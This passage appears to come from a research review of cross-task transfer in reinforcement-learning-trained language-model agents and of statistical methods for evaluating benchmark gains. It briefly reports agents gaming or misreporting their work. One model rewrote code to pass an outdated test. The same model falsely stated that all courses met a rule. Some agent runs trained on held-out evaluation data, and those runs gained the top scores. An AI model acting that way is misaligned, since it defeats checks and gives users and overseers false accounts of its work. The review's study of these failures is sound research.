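Cheng and colleagues followed their comparison of sandbox and text-only modes with a training experiment. They used ordinary reading tasks, in which a model answers questions about an encyclopedia article, a story, a news report or an academic text, but stored the texts as files in the sandbox. They split research papers into several files, such as one for the introduction and one for the methods, and put short texts among unrelated files. The model had to find the right file, read it and write its answer to another file. A simple rule scored the answer to give the reward for RL.

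To see which tasks helped, they trained four copies of Qwen3-4B, the small model that had mostly done worse with a computer than without one. Each copy trained in sandbox mode on a different set of tasks: the reading tasks with the text in files, the same tasks with the text in the prompt, mathematics problems, or software repairs from a collection called R2E-Gym. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points. The first two columns of figures are averages over the six subjects outside programming.

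| Training tasks | Sandbox mode | Text-only mode | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, text in files | +10.0 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Mathematics | +8.0 | +1.6 | +4.0 |
| Reading, text in the prompt | +5.4 | +0.8 | +5.0 |
| Software repair | +0.2 | +0.5 | +6.2 |

Sandbox training on reading or mathematics tasks improved performance in other subjects, but training on programming tasks hardly did. The copy of the model trained on software repair did learn from its training, since it improved the most on SWE-bench Verified. In sandbox mode, it gained 4.0 percentage points in both mathematics and instruction following but lost 4.4 in physics and 1.5 in chemistry.

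Xie and colleagues found that training a model on software repair does not always help it with other programming tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on R2E-Gym raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 7.0% to 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified but cut its score on writing tests from 9.0% to 4.4%. Training on another collection of repair tasks cut the test-writing score to 2.8%, while a third collection raised it slightly, to 10.6%. Given these results, it is not surprising that training on repair did little for physics.

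The software tasks may also have been too hard for the model to learn much from. Before this training, Qwen3-4B solved only 11.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If it also failed every attempt at many of the training tasks, it could not have learned from them. A stronger model or easier programming tasks might have produced more transfer.

The two sets of reading tasks give the cleanest comparison because they differed only in where the text was placed. Putting it in files rather than in the prompt nearly doubled the average gain, which supports the idea that having to explore the environment matters. Much of the difference comes from mathematics, where the gain was 20.8 pp with files and 5.2 pp with prompts. Over the other five subjects, the average gains were 7.9 and 5.4 pp respectively, and the copy trained with the text in its prompt did better in biomedicine and on SWE-bench Verified. Repeated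 training runs would show how much of such a difference is due to chance.

### Recovering lost points and making progress

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 46.0% on mathematics in text mode but only 32.5% in sandbox mode, where it had a computer. After training on file-based reading tasks, its sandbox score rose by 20.8 percentage points to 53.3%. Of that gain, 13.5 points only brought the model back to its original text score, and the remaining 7.3 points were an improvement on it.

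We can make the same adjustment for all six subjects by comparing each trained copy's sandbox score with the better of the untrained model's two scores. The average gain then falls from 10.0 to 5.7 pp for the copy trained on reading in files, and from 8.0 to about 3.7 pp for the one trained on mathematics. For the copy trained on software repair, the gain becomes a loss of 4.1 pp, so a user would have done better on average with the untrained model in its better mode for each subject.

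The model's behaviour also suggests recovery. Before training, it took an average of 23.7 turns per task and ran computations in 2.9% of those turns. After training, it took 7.0 turns and ran computations in 7.2% of them, so the number of computing turns per task fell from about 0.7 to 0.5. The model mainly learned to stop wasting turns, which is a useful but modest improvement.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on the reading tasks in text-only mode. This is a good control for the effect of the environment, because the starting model and the source of the tasks were the same. Training with files in the sandbox helped this model more than training in text, even when it was tested in text-only mode. The sandbox-trained copy gained 10.0 pp in sandbox mode and 1.5 pp in text-only mode, while the text-trained copy gained about 2.4 pp in sandbox mode and lost 0.3 pp in text-only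 mode.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the text-only gain to habits that the model learned in the sandbox and kept using without it. Phrases such as "let's verify" rose from 20.2 to 36.9 per text-only answer. Counting them in the text-trained copy's answers would show whether the sandbox caused the increase. The text-only gain was also uneven, with mathematics rising by 5.0 pp while physics and instruction following barely changed.

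The results for Qwen3-Coder, which could already use a computer well, give less support to that explanation. In text-only tests, it gained about 1.2 pp on average whether it had trained in the sandbox or in text. In sandbox mode it gained 2.3 pp on average, but nearly all of this came from a 12.2 pp rise on long documents, while the other five subjects rose by an average of 0.3 pp. The long-document test is the one most like the training, since in both the model answers questions about documents in a folder. So Qwen3-Coder mostly got better at the kind of task it had practised, while Qwen3-4B gained across subjects because it had so much to learn about using a computer.

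### Reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, published two studies in 2026 on what models learn from its tasks. The company has a commercial interest in finding that this learning generalises, but both studies include enough detail for readers to judge the evidence.

In October, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, reported on Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight programming model with a trillion parameters. They trained it by RL alone on 1,000 changes to existing software projects and 700 tasks in a command-line environment. Experts wrote the tasks, and the model never saw the checks that scored the requested work. For the changes to projects, the reward was

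R = G × (requested checks passed ÷ all requested checks)

where G is 1 if every test of the project's existing behaviour still passes, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks a single existing feature scores 0. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward was just the share of checks passed.

Partial credit matters because RL learns only from differences within a group of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and there are G attempts in a group, the chance that all succeed or all fail is

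q^G + (1 − q)^G

With eight attempts per group (G = 8) and a 5% chance that each attempt passes (q = 0.05), a pass-or-fail reward would leave 66% of groups with no training signal, because every attempt in them would get the same reward. Partial credit would still give an attempt that meets eleven requirements a higher reward than one that meets five.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after training. The model trained in a simple loop based on the mini-swe-agent harness, which offers only a command line.

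| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 |

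All six scores rose. Chance is unlikely to explain the gains taken together, although several of the individual gains are uncertain. DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 and SWE-Marathon came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks, so the added training is unlikely to have contained their answers. The test tasks are also larger than the training tasks. SWE-Marathon, for example, gives an agent up to ten hours to build a complete system.

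Evidence of transfer to new harnesses comes from only two of the six results. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from one solved task to five. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it gained 14.6 percentage points, but the score before training comes from Artificial Analysis, so training may not account for the whole gain. On DeepSWE, the public score for the untrained model was 31.0%, while Mehta and colleagues got 26.5% from the same model in the same harness. A similar 4.5-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would not eliminate the gain, but it could change it considerably.

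All six benchmarks test technical work in a command-line environment, and most of it is programming. The study is evidence that an agent trained on programming can do longer and less familiar programming tasks, including in a new harness. It does not test whether the agent got better at other kinds of work.

### Four habits in the trained agent's work

Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks to find out what had changed. Most of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were close to success. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested work, and 84% of failed attempts left all existing behaviour intact.

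From the comparison, they described four habits of the trained model: it kept to every stated requirement until the end, tested what the task asked for, avoided breaking what already worked, and found independent evidence that its result was correct.

One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework. The untrained model built nearly everything but put two functions outside the object they were supposed to belong to, and it passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. In another task, default values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The untrained model handled only anonymous functions and tested only those, while the trained model started from the example of a named function in the instructions.

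Protecting existing work mattered in a task to fix web pages whose contents jumped around while loading. The untrained model stopped the jumping partly by deleting two components that the instructions said to keep. The clearest example of the last habit comes from a task to write a program that decompresses Zstandard files, with no existing Zstandard program to check it against. The trained model also wrote a compressor, so that it could compress a file, decompress it and see whether the result matched the original.

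This last case is good evidence that the habit isn't tied to a subject, because the training tasks included no compression. The reward also plausibly favours all four habits. An agent that can't see the scoring tests does better if it tests its own work thoroughly, and one that breaks an existing feature gets no reward.

However, Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model passed. In any such pair, the failed attempt contains a mistake that the successful one avoided. Two runs of the same model would also produce such pairs. On DeepSWE, the untrained model solved 30 tasks in their own run, while its public score corresponds to 35. Someone who read only the tasks solved in the better run could conclude that the model had better habits in that run.

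This objection applies less to the number of steps, because Mehta and colleagues counted steps over all tasks, passed or failed. On DeepSWE, the median dropped by about a third, from 150 steps to 98. On Terminal-Bench 3, it dropped by about a quarter, from 102 steps to 78. The trained model therefore did not succeed just by working longer.

A small increase in carefulness could produce large gains. On a task with 20 independent requirements, meeting each one 98% of the time instead of 95% raises the chance of completing the whole task from 36% to 67%. The model may already have had these habits and now use them more consistently.

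### From office work to software repair

Surge AI's August study comes closer to testing general ability, because it trained a model in one field and tested it in another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and planning. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 turns and used several programs. None of the tasks was software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

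*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, adds other tests. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reserved tasks | The same kind as in training | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 |
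| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The gains outside training were a third to a sixth of the gain on the reserved tasks, except on Toolathlon, where the gain was larger. Surge AI modelled its collection on Toolathlon and reused some of its tools and their descriptions. The software tests also had a partly familiar interface. The companion paper lists terminals among the programs in the training tasks, so the model had been trained to use terminal commands, though not to repair software with them.

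It is also uncertain which part of the training caused the gain. The untrained model almost never completed the office tasks, so RL had few successes to reinforce. Surge AI therefore first used SFT on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, then applied RL, and tested the combined result. Kimi K2.6 worked only on the office tasks, so its attempts contained no software repairs, but they showed how a stronger agent plans, reads results and checks its work. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro could come mostly from imitating those habits.

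Imitation alone can have a large effect on a model of this family. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on successful attempts by Qwen3.7-Max. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 11.9 points without any RL. The training used command-line tasks, so the result is not evidence of transfer from office work. But it suggests that crediting RL with a gain of 5.8 pp is risky when a similar warm-up came before the RL.

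The RL reward also encouraged effort directly. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria still received 0.05 for each tool call up to six, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using a range of tools. It could therefore receive 0.40 without meeting any criteria. In an earlier evaluation, the model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0.0% to 16.5%. Part of that gain may have come from the model attempting tasks it used to give up on. Surge AI did not train a comparison model without this part of the reward.

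Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not compare the model with a copy given an equal amount of training on software. Without that comparison, nobody can judge whether office work is a good substitute for practice in software or a poor one that helps a little. A second and third pass through the same 363 tasks made the model worse, so more training of the same kind does not always increase the benefit.

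### What changed in the office-trained model

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call goal-directed execution, an agent's ability to stay on track during a long task. They divide it into choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping the larger goal in mind, and checking that the work is done.

In one office task, the agent had to plan a student's courses, all at second-year level. The untrained model noted this rule and identified a course called STAT1010 as breaking it. Later, while repairing an overloaded semester, it chose STAT1010 anyway and reported that every course met the rule. The untrained model made a similar mistake in a software task that required it to keep certain control characters in a text. Its program did this correctly at first, but when an outdated test failed, the model changed the program to satisfy the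 test. The trained model kept to the original requirement in both tasks.

The untrained model failed to verify its work in similar ways. In a library task, it extracted 44 books from a spreadsheet without checking whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet and found the same 347 authors in both. In a software task, the untrained model moved some functions and checked that they were available in their new location, but didn't check whether other parts of the program still called them from the old one.

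These cases have the same weakness as those in the October study. Ritchie and colleagues analysed the 103 tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model passed, 77 of them from SWE-Bench Pro. The trained model solved only about 42 more of that benchmark's 731 tasks than the untrained model did. If the counts come from the same runs, it also failed about 35 tasks that the untrained model had solved. It might have lost track of requirements and skipped checks in those attempts. Ritchie and colleagues also derived the four categories from the cases, with help from a language model that traced the failures, so the cases can't serve as an independent test of the categories.

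The counts over all 731 tasks are better evidence, since they include the trained model's failures.

| Behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that read files or search | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Retrieved text the agent had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Attempts that ran a standard test program | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts that edited files again after a test passed | 5.9% | 12.9% |

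The share of attempts that included a formal test nearly doubled, rising by about 36 percentage points, although no training task involved repairing software. This is the strongest evidence in either study that a working habit can transfer from one field to another. That conclusion holds whether the model learned the habit by imitating Kimi K2.6 or through RL. However, the share of attempts that succeeded rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Running tests doesn't help much if the agent writes the wrong ones or can't fix the problems they reveal.

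### Where training stayed narrow

Other experiments have produced much smaller gains outside the training environment. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B in the simulated shop WebShop and raised its score there by 72.56 points, from 15.30 to 87.86. Its average score in four other environments rose by 6.29 points, with larger gains in a simulated household (9.87) and a grid world (9.08) and the smallest in answering questions with a search engine (2.18). The average gain of 6.29 points was about a twelfth of the gain in WebShop, although training the 3B model in any of the other four environments led to less transfer on average.

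Their analysis of failures directly challenges the habits explanation. They had a language model sort failed attempts by cause. In every environment, more than 10% of failures involved what they call confirmation bias, in which a trained agent is overconfident and doesn't check its work. In WebShop, losing track of the situation caused 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. One agent trained in the household environment kept repeating nearly the same search and never refined its query. So RL on long tasks does not reliably produce agents that verify their work and keep track of what they know, and an agent that does so in a familiar environment may not do so in a new one.

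Each of Xi and colleagues' agents practised in one environment with a few fixed commands, whereas Surge AI's office tasks covered 27 categories. After training in WebShop alone, the 7B model gained 7 points in a crafting game it hadn't practised. When it trained in WebShop and then in a second environment, also not the crafting game, it gained 10 to 16 points. But adding the grid world BabyAI after training in the crafting game cut the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

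*ToolSpace* (2026) also distinguishes operating a tool from organising a piece of work. In its comparison, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on tasks confined to a single environment scored below 10 on each of four benchmarks that require long tasks across several environments. According to the paper, such training corrects the form of a model's tool calls but does not teach it to combine tools. After training on tasks that cross environments, a 35-billion-parameter model rose from 8.2 to 45.8 on one of these benchmarks, AutomationBench. *ToolSpace* introduces this training data itself, so others need to repeat the comparison.

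The most direct evidence against programming as a source of general agent skill comes from a much larger model. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the developers used RL to train a version of the model on synthetic tasks with a wide range of tools. To isolate the effect of these tasks, they left out all other RL data and switched off extended reasoning. The model's scores on other agent benchmarks rose substantially. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose RL environments covered only code and search, showed no improvement on the same benchmarks.

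This fits the small effect of software repair on Qwen3-4B. But the two DeepSeek models may differ in more than their environments, and the synthetic tasks were probably more like the benchmarks than the programming tasks were. The comparison is good evidence that training on code and search is not enough for general tool use. It doesn't establish that this training contributes nothing, or that a wider range of programming tasks would also be insufficient.

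Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, tested one model after each of eight stages of training at Amazon, so the programming stage can be examined separately. After RL on about 4,000 software and command-line tasks, the model's score fell from 87.6% to 87.4% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and from 96.2% to 95.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval. The preceding stage, which trained general tool use, had raised these scores by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points respectively.

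Those flat scores are weak evidence against transfer. The model had less than 4 pp left to gain on IFEval, and it had already trained extensively on mathematics and instructions. The programming stage, which Chang and colleagues describe as a short run, raised SWE-bench Verified by only 2.2 pp and Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 1.4 pp. If transfer is a fraction of the gain in training, as in Xi and colleagues' experiment, gains this small would produce almost no transfer. The experiment does show that a model can get some programming practice without getting worse at mathematics or instruction following.

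The general tool-use stage raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a test of short programs, by 2.2 percentage points, and the programming stage raised it by 2.3. These similar gains suggest that practice with programming tasks helped no more with writing short programs than practice with other tools did, though both gains may be partly chance.

### The habits explanation and how to test it

The proposed mechanism is that long tasks in different fields make the same demands. An agent sets a goal, acts, reads the result, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. In a long task, it does this for goals nested within other goals. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one successful attempt at an office task as 53 such goals, nested up to ten levels deep, although the agent made only 42 tool calls. An error at a low level, such as a missing figure in a table, can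 spoil everything that depends on it. An agent that learns to check each part would therefore benefit in a spreadsheet or a software project, even if it learned nothing about the subject, which the model may already know from pre-training.

This would explain why the office-trained model ran more tests and why the October model handled unfamiliar subjects such as compression. It could also explain why software training helped Qwen3-4B so little, since most of the tests given to that model were short questions with one answer, which leave few chances to neglect a larger goal. Liu and colleagues suggested from their experiments with simulated shops and households that the demands of an environment may matter more than its subject.

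But simpler explanations fit much of the same evidence. The models may have become more persistent, made fewer malformed tool calls, or copied the style of a stronger agent, and any of these could raise scores on several kinds of long task. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a model that has only learned to make correct tool calls will gain nothing more once its calls are correct, while a model that has learned to verify its work might keep improving as tasks get longer.

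Xie and colleagues' experiments with programming agents are a good model for separating such explanations, because they changed one property of the training examples at a time. Besides testing the plan-only variant described earlier, they found that training on the longest quarter of the attempts worked much better than training on an equal number of the shortest. Training on the projects used in the test worked no better than training on other projects, which is evidence that the gains did not come from remembering details of those projects.

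Xie and colleagues also found that training their model on attempts by OpenAI's o3-mini made it worse, because o3-mini often put its reasoning and its commands in separate turns. The model learned to produce turns of reasoning and stopped using tools. When they joined the turns together, the same attempts became useful for training. Researchers studying working habits therefore have to rule out differences in format before they credit a model with better planning.

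The same method could test whether the habit of checking work transfers from office tasks to software tasks. An experimenter would train one copy of a model on successful office attempts and another on the same attempts with the checking steps removed. The experimenter could add harmless extra reading to the second set to keep the amount of text equal. If the habits explanation is right, the copy trained without checks should do worse on software tasks, and the difference should be largest on tasks where an early mistake is easy to miss.

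For RL, the October study suggests a more specific prediction, because Mehta and colleagues link each habit to a property of the tasks or the reward. If they are right, removing G from the reward, so that an agent can break existing features without losing credit, should weaken the habit of protecting existing work and leave the other three mostly unchanged. If all four habits weaken equally, or none does, the proposed link is wrong.

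An experiment on the office tasks would need at least four trained copies of one model. The first would get only the warm-up, and the second would get the warm-up followed by RL. The third would get the same amount of training on software, and the fourth would practise with the same office tools on short tasks that need no planning. The fourth matters most for explaining the results, because if it improves as much on software as the copy trained on long tasks, the cause is probably familiarity with tools.

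Judges shouldn't know which model produced each attempt. They should read a random sample of all attempts, including attempts at tasks that only the untrained model solved, and pairs in which both attempts come from the untrained model. The tests should also include work with no program to run, such as finding two contract clauses that contradict each other after several rounds of revision. An agent that has only learned to run software tests would gain little on such work.

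Before any of this, an experimenter could run a quick check by adding a few sentences to the untrained model's instructions, telling it to list the requirements, reread them before finishing and look for evidence that could prove its answer wrong. If this closed most of the gap with the trained model, the training would mainly have made the model do unprompted what it could already do when asked.

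## Statistical strength: how large a gain must be

After RL on reading tasks in the sandbox, Qwen3-4B solved 64 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 56. The eight extra tasks could reflect transfer or luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of luck. Data noise comes from which questions are in the test, and prediction noise comes from a model answering the same question differently on different attempts. A claim about ability extends beyond the questions in a test, so it has to allow for both.

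### The error in a score and in a difference

The standard error is roughly how far a score typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If a model attempts n independent tasks once each and solves a proportion p of them, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Cheng and colleagues give no error bars, so the calculations for their model are this reference's own. On the 300 prompts of IFBench, the instruction-following test, Qwen3-4B scored 29.0% in sandbox mode before training, with a standard error of 2.6 pp. After training it scored 38.7%, with a standard error of 2.8 pp. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

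standard error of difference = √(2.6² + 2.8²) = 3.8 pp

The gain of 9.7 pp is about 2.5 standard errors. If training had changed nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 5%, which corresponds to about 1.96 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, runs from about 2 to 17 pp. The model probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

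The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11.2% to 12.8%. The standard error of the difference is 2.1 pp, so the gain of 1.6 pp is 0.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 44% of the time. This result doesn't show that the training transferred to software repair, but it doesn't rule transfer out either, because the interval runs from −2.4 to +5.6 pp.

### Thirty problems, sixteen attempts each

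Sixteen attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems make 480 attempts, but these should not be treated as n = 480 in the formula, because attempts at the same problem are not independent. If a model always solved half the problems and always failed the rest, the 15 extra attempts at each would add no information about how it would do on other problems.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the correct calculation for n problems with K attempts each:

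standard error² = (variance between problems + average variance within a problem ÷ K) ÷ n

In Miller's worked example, the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between problems is then 1/12 and the average variance within a problem is 1/6. With 30 problems, the standard error is 9.1 pp for one attempt each and 5.6 pp for 16 attempts each. One attempt at each of 480 different problems would reduce it to 2.3 pp. Sixteen attempts at each of 30 problems give about the same standard error as single attempts at 80 different problems. Even unlimited attempts at the 30 problems would leave a standard error of 5.3 pp.

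Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of problems times the number of repeats, and they use the same weights in their pooled significance test. AIME's 30 problems, repeated 16 times each, therefore count as much as 480 different problems.

Questions can also depend on each other when they share material. Miller calls groups of such questions clusters and adjusts the standard error for how strongly scores within a cluster are correlated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one. The 100 questions in the long-document test AA-LCR share 30 sets of documents, and the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from 11 software projects, so the ordinary formula may understate the standard error on both.

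The table applies the formula to all seven of Qwen3-4B's sandbox scores. The errors it gives for mathematics and long documents are too large because the calculation assumes one attempt per problem, although the model made more than one.

| Test subject | Problems | Gain (pp) | Standard error (pp) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| Physics | 650 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
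| Chemistry | 450 | 14.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Biomedicine | 500 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Long documents | 100 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Instruction following | 300 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Software repair | 500 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Only chemistry and instruction following have gains larger than 1.96 standard errors. But the average gain over the six subjects outside programming is 10.0 pp, about four times its standard error of 2.4 pp. The evidence that the model improved overall in sandbox mode is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improved in most individual subjects.

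The same calculation shows weaker evidence for a gain in the text-only scores, which Cheng and colleagues use to argue that habits from the sandbox carry over to ordinary answers. The average text-only gain was 1.5 pp, with a standard error of 2.5 pp, so chance could easily explain it. That remains true even if every repeated attempt counts as a new problem, which lowers the standard error to 1.2 pp and makes the gain 1.3 standard errors.

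### Comparing two models task by task

The formula for a difference assumes that the two scores come from separate sets of tasks. In most training experiments, both models attempt the same tasks, and the same ones tend to be hard for both. A paired test accounts for this by counting only the tasks where one model succeeded and the other failed.

The office-trained model of Ritchie and colleagues had a net gain of 5.8 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, with 77 newly solved tasks and about 35 newly failed ones, if both counts come from the same runs.

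If training had made no difference, each of these 112 changes would have been equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test compares the imbalance with what chance would produce:

(77 − 35) ÷ √(77 + 35) = 42 ÷ 10.6 = 4.0

The unpaired calculation gives only 2.6 standard errors. Both results are significant, but the p-value is about 0.009 unpaired and less than 0.0001 paired. With a smaller gain, significance could depend on which test was used.

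Readers can rarely run a paired test because few papers publish the result for every task. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score, so readers can use the second to estimate the first. For the office-trained model, this estimate is 1.5 to 1.6 pp, compared with 1.4 pp from the task counts. For Qwen3-4B, it raises the instruction-following gain to about 3.6 standard errors but leaves software repair at about 1.1 and the text-only average below 1.

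Pairing can detect even smaller differences when combined with repeated attempts. For models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single attempts. With pairing and averaging over many attempts, 2 to 4 points is enough.

### Pooling several benchmarks

A gain may be too small to establish on any one benchmark but clear across several. In a study of RL on programming tasks, Mehta and colleagues found a gain of 4.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, with a p-value of 0.059. They pooled this result with those from four other sets of tasks using the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the models within each benchmark before combining the results.

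If training had changed nothing, the trained model's expected share of all successes on each benchmark would be half. The table shows how far its actual share exceeded that.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Expected after if no change | Excess | p-value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 439 | 474 | 456.5 | 17.5 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 35 | 49 | 42.0 | 7.0 | 0.055 |
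| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 60 | 73 | 66.5 | 6.5 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.089 |

The total excess is 35.5 tasks. Chance would typically produce an excess or shortfall of about 10.5, so the result is 3.4 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of 0.0007. On the three sets released after Surge AI had collected its training tasks (DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4 and SWE-Marathon), the p-value is 0.004. Mehta and colleagues left Terminal-Bench 3 out of the pool because Terminal-Bench 4 reuses most of its tasks, and including both would count the shared tasks twice.

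Pooling supports a conclusion about the average gain. Mehta and colleagues estimate a common gain of 7.0 pp, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.0. The individual gains remain uncertain, particularly the 20 pp gain on SWE-Marathon, whose interval runs from −3 to 42.

Two of the scores before training came from outside organisations. Without those two benchmarks, the pooled p-value rises to 0.02, so the overall result is weaker but doesn't depend on them.

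### Many tests and chosen results

Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. With seven independent tests and no real effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^7, or 30%. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the seven p-values to be below 0.05 ÷ 7, the next below 0.05 ÷ 6, and so on until one fails. In the table for Qwen3-4B, chemistry passes easily. Instruction following has a p-value of 0.012, which misses its threshold of 0.0083, though a paired test might well bring it below.

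The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method to every comparison between models, not just those a user might want to report. It also offers the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant.

No correction works if a paper leaves out the tests that failed. Mehta and colleagues state that they evaluated only the six benchmarks they report, and that they decided in advance to use the final saved copy of the model. Choosing the best-scoring copy afterwards can show a gain when the model has not improved. If ten saved copies are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 pp, the best of the ten will score about 2.3 pp above their true level on average.

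### Running the same agent again

Random variation can change the result of a long task at many points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), ten times each, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 pp. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computing hardware and software can still change a word.

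In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django. In one run, it then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The standard error of a single run already allows for this kind of luck, so the finding is mainly a warning about scores without error bars. It also helps in planning an experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d on the same tasks, an experimenter needs about

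runs of each agent = 16 × s² ÷ d²

where s is the standard deviation between runs. Using the median value that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 1.5 pp, detecting a 2 pp difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 pp takes 36. A gain like Qwen3-4B's 1.6 pp would take about 14. More runs remove only prediction noise, so the answer would still apply to those 500 tasks and not to software repair in general.

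The problem can be worse when a team has only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent software and model 52 times each. Results varied more between identical runs of one combination than average results varied between the six combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

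Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. A developer who kept the best result without checking the code would have chosen one of them. Even the programs that followed the rules kept only a third of their gain over the starting version when tested on flights from the following year. A test on new data is therefore needed to show whether a gain carries over, even when repeated runs have shown that it is not luck.

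### Machines, benchmark versions and weak baselines

Scores can also vary with the computing resources an agent is given. If its container has too little memory, a correct program may crash before it finishes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6 pp gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. That is more than twice the 2.8 pp that office training added on Terminal-Bench 2. The comparison can still be fair if both models ran on the same setup. The risk is greatest when the score before training comes from someone else's machines, as it did for Mehta and colleagues on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although their gain there was 14.6 pp. Terminal-Bench's developers have since followed Anthropic's method to adjust the time, memory and processing power for each task in version 4.0.

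Changes to a benchmark's tasks can also raise scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost unchanged. Comparing an old model on version 2.0 with a new one on version 2.1 could therefore produce a large false gain, but testing both on the same version would usually rank them correctly.

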